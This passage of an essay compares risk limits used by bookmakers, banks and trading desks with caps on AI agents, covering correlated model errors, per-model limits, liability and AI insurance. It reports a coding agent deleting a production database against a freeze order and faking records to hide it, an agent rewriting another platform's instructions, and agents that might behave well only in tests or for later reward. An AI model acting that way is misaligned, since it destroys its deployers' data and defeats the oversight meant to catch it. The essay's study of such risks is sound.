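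Incident reports alone can't settle the question. An agent that is waiting for a better opportunity won't appear in them, so a list of impulsive failures is what one would expect whether or not patient agents exist. Experiments that change what the agent has to gain from waiting would be more informative:

| Change | Expected result of error or overreach | Expected result of patience |
|---|---|---|
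| Raise the stakes but keep the task equally difficult | Failures stay about as common | Failures concentrate at the highest stakes |
| Tell the agent that no later task or promotion will follow | Little change | More failures |
| State the limits of the task more clearly | Fewer errors, though overreach may continue | Little change once the stakes are high |
| Make the test harder to recognise | Some increase if the agent is merely more careful in tests | A large increase when the stakes are high |

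The second experiment comes closest to the economists' models, where a dishonest party behaves well for the sake of later rounds. A company could give an agent 1,000 simulated refund tasks after telling it that a promotion would follow, and 1,000 similar tasks after telling it that they were its last. If the agent overpaid on 2 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second, there would be a serious possibility that it was behaving better in the first group to win the promotion, although the company would have to check that the message about last tasks hadn't confused it. If it overpaid on 2 per cent of each group, the result would be reassuring only to the extent that the agent believed the refunds were real.

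## Where does the comparison with betting and finance fail?

Bookmakers, trading firms and banks designed their limits for people and companies. An AI agent differs from a bettor, a trader or a borrower in ways that weaken some of those limits and make others useless.

### Who gains from skill

A bookmaker cuts a skilled customer's limit because it pays the customer's winnings. A company that deploys an agent keeps what the agent earns or saves, so it wants to give its most skilled agents the highest limits.

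A bookmaker lowers the limit of a customer who keeps beating the closing odds. A retailer can also use an AI agent's track record to set its limit, but raise the limit when the agent's refunds keep passing random audits. Raising it is safe only if the agent's aims match the retailer's, since a capable agent with other aims can do more damage than a clumsy one.

Stake factors are better suited to limiting the agent's customers than the agent itself. A retailer could let its agent pay most people up to 50 dollars but give someone who has reported five missing parcels this year a factor of 0.2. The agent could then pay that person at most 10 dollars before a member of staff reviewed the claim. Like a bookmaker, the retailer would sometimes limit an honest customer, such as one whose parcels really were stolen.

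| | Bookmaker and bettor | Bank and borrower | Desk and trader | Company and AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains from the other party's skill | The bettor | Mostly the borrower | The firm, less a bonus | The company |
| When results appear | Within days | Over months or years | Daily, at market prices | Sometimes never |
| What the other party can lose | The stake | Property and credit record | Bonus and job | Nothing |

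The trader is the closest match to the AI agent, since both act with a firm's money and the firm's software can check every order before sending it. The bank's borrower is a weaker match. Banks do raise limits after good conduct, but a borrower uses the money for her own purposes, and the bank earns only interest however well she does. Banking is a better guide to dealing with the agent's vendor, because if the vendor has promised to pay for the agent's errors, the company has to judge whether the vendor could pay.

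Even a trader is an imperfect match for an AI agent, because a trader deals in a known list of assets and the firm can't make a thousand copies of a trader overnight.

### Losses without a fixed payout

A bookmaker knows the most it can lose on a bet before accepting it, but an agent's action may cost almost nothing to carry out and still do enormous damage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Replit's coding agent deleted a production database after being told to freeze all changes, then faked about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion. A spending cap would not have prevented either action.

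Trading firms also face losses with no fixed ceiling, since someone who sells borrowed shares can lose far more than the sale brought in. But those losses are in money, so a firm can hold capital against them. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that capital has no equivalent for agents. A dollar of capital covers a dollar of loss from any source, but no reserve can make leaked customer records secret again.

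If a company never wants an agent to take a harmful action, it has to remove the agent's permission to take it. Giving the action a price and charging it to a budget isn't enough, because an agent with a large enough budget could still take it at any finite price. For example, if the company prices the deletion of a customer's record at 200 dollars, an agent with a 10,000-dollar budget can delete 50 records.

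Review is a weaker substitute than it may seem. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of a customer-service agent, a reviewer who looked at a harmful action blocked it nine times in ten. Review alone still let through about 660 irreversible transfers per million sessions, with a median size of about 80,000 dollars. The parameters are illustrative, but a small failure rate will produce many large losses at that volume.

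Nagaraj and Lee also prove that no amount of review or reversal can bring irreversible harm within an acceptable limit. They assume that review can't intercept the irreversible action. But a manager who must approve a payment before the software sends it can intercept it, so advance approval is an imperfect form of prevention. Sometimes the company can make the action reversible instead. If a coding agent works on a copy of the database, recovering from a deletion takes only the time needed to make another copy.

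### Errors that nobody settles

A football bet settles within days, but a retailer may never learn that its agent overpaid a customer. An agent's recorded losses may therefore be low only because nobody has looked for them, which undermines any rule triggered by losses, such as a trading firm's 5 per cent loss limit.

Random audits can replace settlement, but they take staff time. Having a second AI model check the first one's work is much cheaper, but the two may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance.

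If an agent makes 100 errors on such questions and the checking model is also wrong on 50 of them, the checking model will approve about 30 of the errors, compared with about 17 if the two models' wrong answers were unrelated. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially those made by the same company as the judge. A checking model can still find many errors cheaply, but people should audit a random sample of the work it approves before the company using the agent raises a limit.

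Insurers usually apply graduated limits to new risks. They offer a little cover, collect data on claims and then offer more. Trout and colleagues expect this approach to fail for AI agents. The length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so claims data soon describe agents that companies no longer use. Trout and colleagues propose using test results to help set prices. Tests give quicker evidence, though an agent may recognise that it is being tested.

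Without claims data, it is also hard to tell whether insurers are covering the right risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of insurance products with 3,054 public AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, a gradual decline in a model's performance, although no recorded incident involved it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Public reports may miss drift because it happens quietly, so the comparison doesn't prove that the cover is useless.

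### A thousand copies of one mistake

A company might run a thousand agents, each capped at 500 dollars a day. If each has a 0.5 per cent chance of losing its whole cap on a given day, the company loses 2,500 dollars a day on average. If the agents fail independently, it will lose more than 5,500 dollars on fewer than 1 day in 100. If they run on one model and always fail together, it will lose 500,000 dollars on 1 day in 200 and nothing on the other days.

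A bank reduces its risk by lending to many small borrowers, but Nagaraj and Lee prove that adding agents doesn't remove a shared risk. Let M be the loss per agent from a shared fault and p the chance of that fault on a given day, with p no higher than 1 per cent. As the number of agents grows, the average loss per agent on the worst 1 per cent of days approaches

M × p ÷ 0.01 + μ

where μ is the average loss from the agents' separate errors. With M at 500 dollars and p at 0.005, the shared fault contributes 250 dollars per agent, whether the company has a thousand agents or a million. In the simulation, 256 independent agents needed a reserve of 153 dollars each to cover all but the worst 1 per cent of outcomes, while 256 agents on one model needed 782 dollars each.

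The rule that makes banks treat connected borrowers as one suggests a cap per model:

sum of the caps of all agents on one model ≤ limit for that model

*Smart Data Portfolios* (2025) proposes a limit of the same form for connected suppliers of training data. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026) simulates how an attack on one vendor spreads through a banking system, and calls concentration limits for AI vendors worth serious study.

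A company that could afford to lose 1 million dollars and used the banks' 25 per cent figure would set the limit at 250,000 dollars per model. To stay within that limit, it could halve each agent's cap or move 500 agents to a second model.

### Do different models fail separately?

Moving agents to a second model helps only if the two models fail at different times. Kim and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they do. Pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even across companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A bank can likewise fail to notice that two borrowers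 depend on the same backer.

Adding more models may not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, which is more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. A company that measures only these pairwise correlations can therefore underestimate the chance that all its models fail at once. Some of the 17 problems may have had wrong answer keys, which would make every model look wrong.

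The results also depend on the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between the errors of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, but an average correlation of 0.90 among the errors of a group of weaker performers. In forecasting, however, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between Claude's errors and Gemini's. It puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. A surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, which probably explains part of the correlation.

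*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that company and model-family names are weak guides to whether models fail independently, and that an audit should compare the models' behaviour. A retailer could run both models on 1,000 old refund claims, including known frauds, and count the frauds that both miss.

### What a cap per model can do

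These studies mostly measure wrong answers to questions. A bad update or a security flaw at one provider is a different kind of failure and usually affects only that provider's models. A cap per model limits the loss from such an event but gives much less protection against a trick that fools most models.

If the company splits its thousand agents equally between two models that fail independently, it will lose 250,000 dollars on about 1 day in 100 and 500,000 dollars on 1 day in 40,000. The average loss stays at 2,500 dollars a day, because faults become twice as frequent and half as large. The split is worthwhile if the company could survive losing 250,000 dollars but not 500,000. If half of one model's faults also hit the other, the company will lose 500,000 dollars on 1 day in 400, only a modest improvement on the 1 in 200 with a single model.

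Agents on different models can still share instructions, tools or data. Trout and colleagues describe an agent that exploited a flaw in Lilli, an AI platform used by more than 40,000 people at McKinsey, and gained the ability to rewrite Lilli's instructions. A company should therefore also group agents by whatever else they share, and ask its vendors which models they use.

Agents that exchange messages can also pass on a malicious instruction. Nagaraj and Lee multiply the average number of an agent's contacts by the chance that each contact passes the instruction on. If the result is below 1, the outbreak stays small. With four contacts and a 50 per cent chance, the result is 2, and a large outbreak reaches about 80 per cent of the agents. Dividing the agents into ten groups that can't communicate with each other limits an outbreak that starts in one group to about 8 per cent of all agents.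 This limit doesn't hold if an attacker can reach all ten groups.

A second model may also be worse at the job. If the company moves half of its million yearly tasks from a model that errs on 2 per cent to one that errs on 3 per cent, it gets 5,000 more errors a year. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests comparing models on the ability a task needs, so that a bank knows how much performance it would lose before it switches. Where the loss is large, lowering every agent's cap may be better than adding a model.

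### An agent with nothing to lose

A lender can seize a borrower's property and a trading firm can dismiss a trader, but an AI agent has no property to seize, and the threat of dismissal affects it only if its training has given it goals that dismissal would interfere with. The usual solution is to hold a company responsible for the agent's errors.

The law doesn't yet settle which company that should be. Wagman points out that when an agent stays within its budget but buys the wrong thing, the loss could fall on the user, the AI provider, the merchant, the shopping platform or the payment company. She suggests assigning it in advance to whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Card companies did something similar by making parties that hadn't adopted chip technology bear certain counterfeit losses, which gave those parties a strong reason to upgrade.

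PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney wanted AI providers to bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions. This would give providers a reason to improve their models, but if they paid for every loss, retailers would have less reason to set caps. A better rule might charge the provider when its model ignores a clear instruction and the retailer when it fails to enforce a limit in its own payment system.

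Liability also works only if the provider can pay, and a start-up with $2 million can't cover a $10 million loss. Large providers already promise to cover some claims, mostly over copyright and model outputs, but Leung and colleagues think they won't accept open-ended liability for everything their customers do with a model.

Escrow would secure part of the debt in advance. A vendor could deposit 20,000 dollars with a third party, which would pay the retailer for proven errors and return the rest after 90 days. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) mentions a proposal for agents to operate with a stake of this kind. The deposit would cover half of the 40,000 dollars the refund agent could lose in two days, but only if the retailer found the errors within 90 days and the third party agreed that they were errors. A vendor with 1,000 customers would also have to set aside 20 million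 dollars.

### Insurance in 2026

An insurer can take over a loss that neither the vendor nor the company could bear. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in ordinary policies that neither mentioned nor priced it. They recommend policies that state clearly what they cover. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells such policies.

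Leung and colleagues list liability cover of $50 million from AIUC and $25 million from Armilla, another specialist. But since January 2026, US insurers that use a common set of standard forms have been able to add an exclusion for generative AI, and W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader one.

The split continued through the year. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported no clear standard, and in November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found that exclusions were spreading through liability policies. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) predicts disputes over the new wording. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that cyber insurers are revising their policies too. An agent that uses its own valid password to delete a database may not count as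 a hacker under a cyber policy.

Some insurers want to control agents as well as cover them. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million and plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Harbor therefore has a reason to block carefully, but one fault shared by many customers could cost more money than Harbor has.

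The largest gap in the insurance market is cover for a model failure that affects many companies at once. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models for over 80 per cent of deployments, and they advise insurers to exclude losses from a provider's failure for now. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers one model's failure across many insured companies. They compare possible remedies, including mutual funds owned by the insured companies, bonds whose investors lose money after a catastrophe, and government support. The bonds would need a measurable trigger, but a trigger such as a provider's outage may not closely match its customers' losses. For the foreseeable future, a company can insure some errors by a single agent but has to limit most of its exposure to connected failures itself.

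### What tight caps cost

A company that limits a good agent has to pay people to do the work the agent isn't allowed to do, whereas a bookmaker that limits a harmless customer gives up a small profit on each bet. Suppose the retailer's staff handle 80 claims a day above the agent's 50-dollar ceiling, at three minutes each, and 60 of those claims are for 100 dollars or less. Raising the ceiling to 100 dollars would save three hours of staff time a day, worth 90 dollars at 30 dollars an hour, but it would also increase the worst loss over two days from 40,000 dollars to 92,000.

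Ignoring smaller errors, the higher ceiling pays for itself if a total failure happens less than about once in 580 days. By the rule of three, the retailer would need about 1,730 days without such a failure to show this, so it can't wait for proof. It can reduce the conflict by adding a total daily budget. If ordinary refunds come to about 10,000 dollars a day, a budget of 15,000 dollars limits the two-day loss to 30,000 dollars, even with the higher ceiling.

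There is little evidence on how much caution costs the wider economy. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60 per cent of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI because they were worried about errors, but the survey doesn't show that slowing down was a mistake. AIUC estimates that poor insurance could cost the US economy 200 billion dollars over a decade, but it got this figure by changing one input to an International Monetary Fund forecast and assuming that the result would change in proportion.

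Competition pushes companies to loosen caps whether or not the evidence supports it. Credit Suisse reduced the margin it required from Archegos after hearing that another bank asked for less. International standards at least limit how much exposure banks can take on to win business, but companies that deploy agents have no comparable common limit. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, each company spends too little on prevention when its failures also harm others.

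Insurers could set a common standard by refusing to cover companies without proper caps. Trout and colleagues point to Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with electrical fires. Its mark became a test of whether equipment was insurable, and later part of the law. The same approach could work for agents once companies need insurance enough to accept the conditions, though insurers may loosen them to win customers.

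| Practice | Verdict | Reason or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Software that blocks orders by size, rate and total | Carries over | It works without trusting the agent |
| Limits set by someone who doesn't profit from the activity | Carries over | Managers who benefit from an agent's output have the same conflict of interest |
| Cutting the limits of skilled customers | Carries over with changes | Apply stake factors to suspicious customers, and raise the limits of skilled agents |
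| Closing line value | Carries over with changes | Use random audits, because an agent's work has no public closing price |
| Loss limits | Carries over with changes | Count errors found by audits and harm that involves no money |
| Higher credit limits after good conduct | Carries over with changes | Judge each skill separately, and test again when the model changes |
| One limit for connected borrowers | Carries over with changes | Group agents by model, tools, instructions and data, and test whether different models fail together |
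| Collateral | Carries over with changes | The vendor or an insurer has to provide the money |
| Spreading risk over many small exposures | Does not carry over to copies of one model | A shared fault can hit every copy at once |
| Capital held against losses | Does not carry over to irreversible harm | Remove the permission or make the action reversible |
| Fear of losing a bonus or a job | Does not carry over | An agent may have no stake in either |
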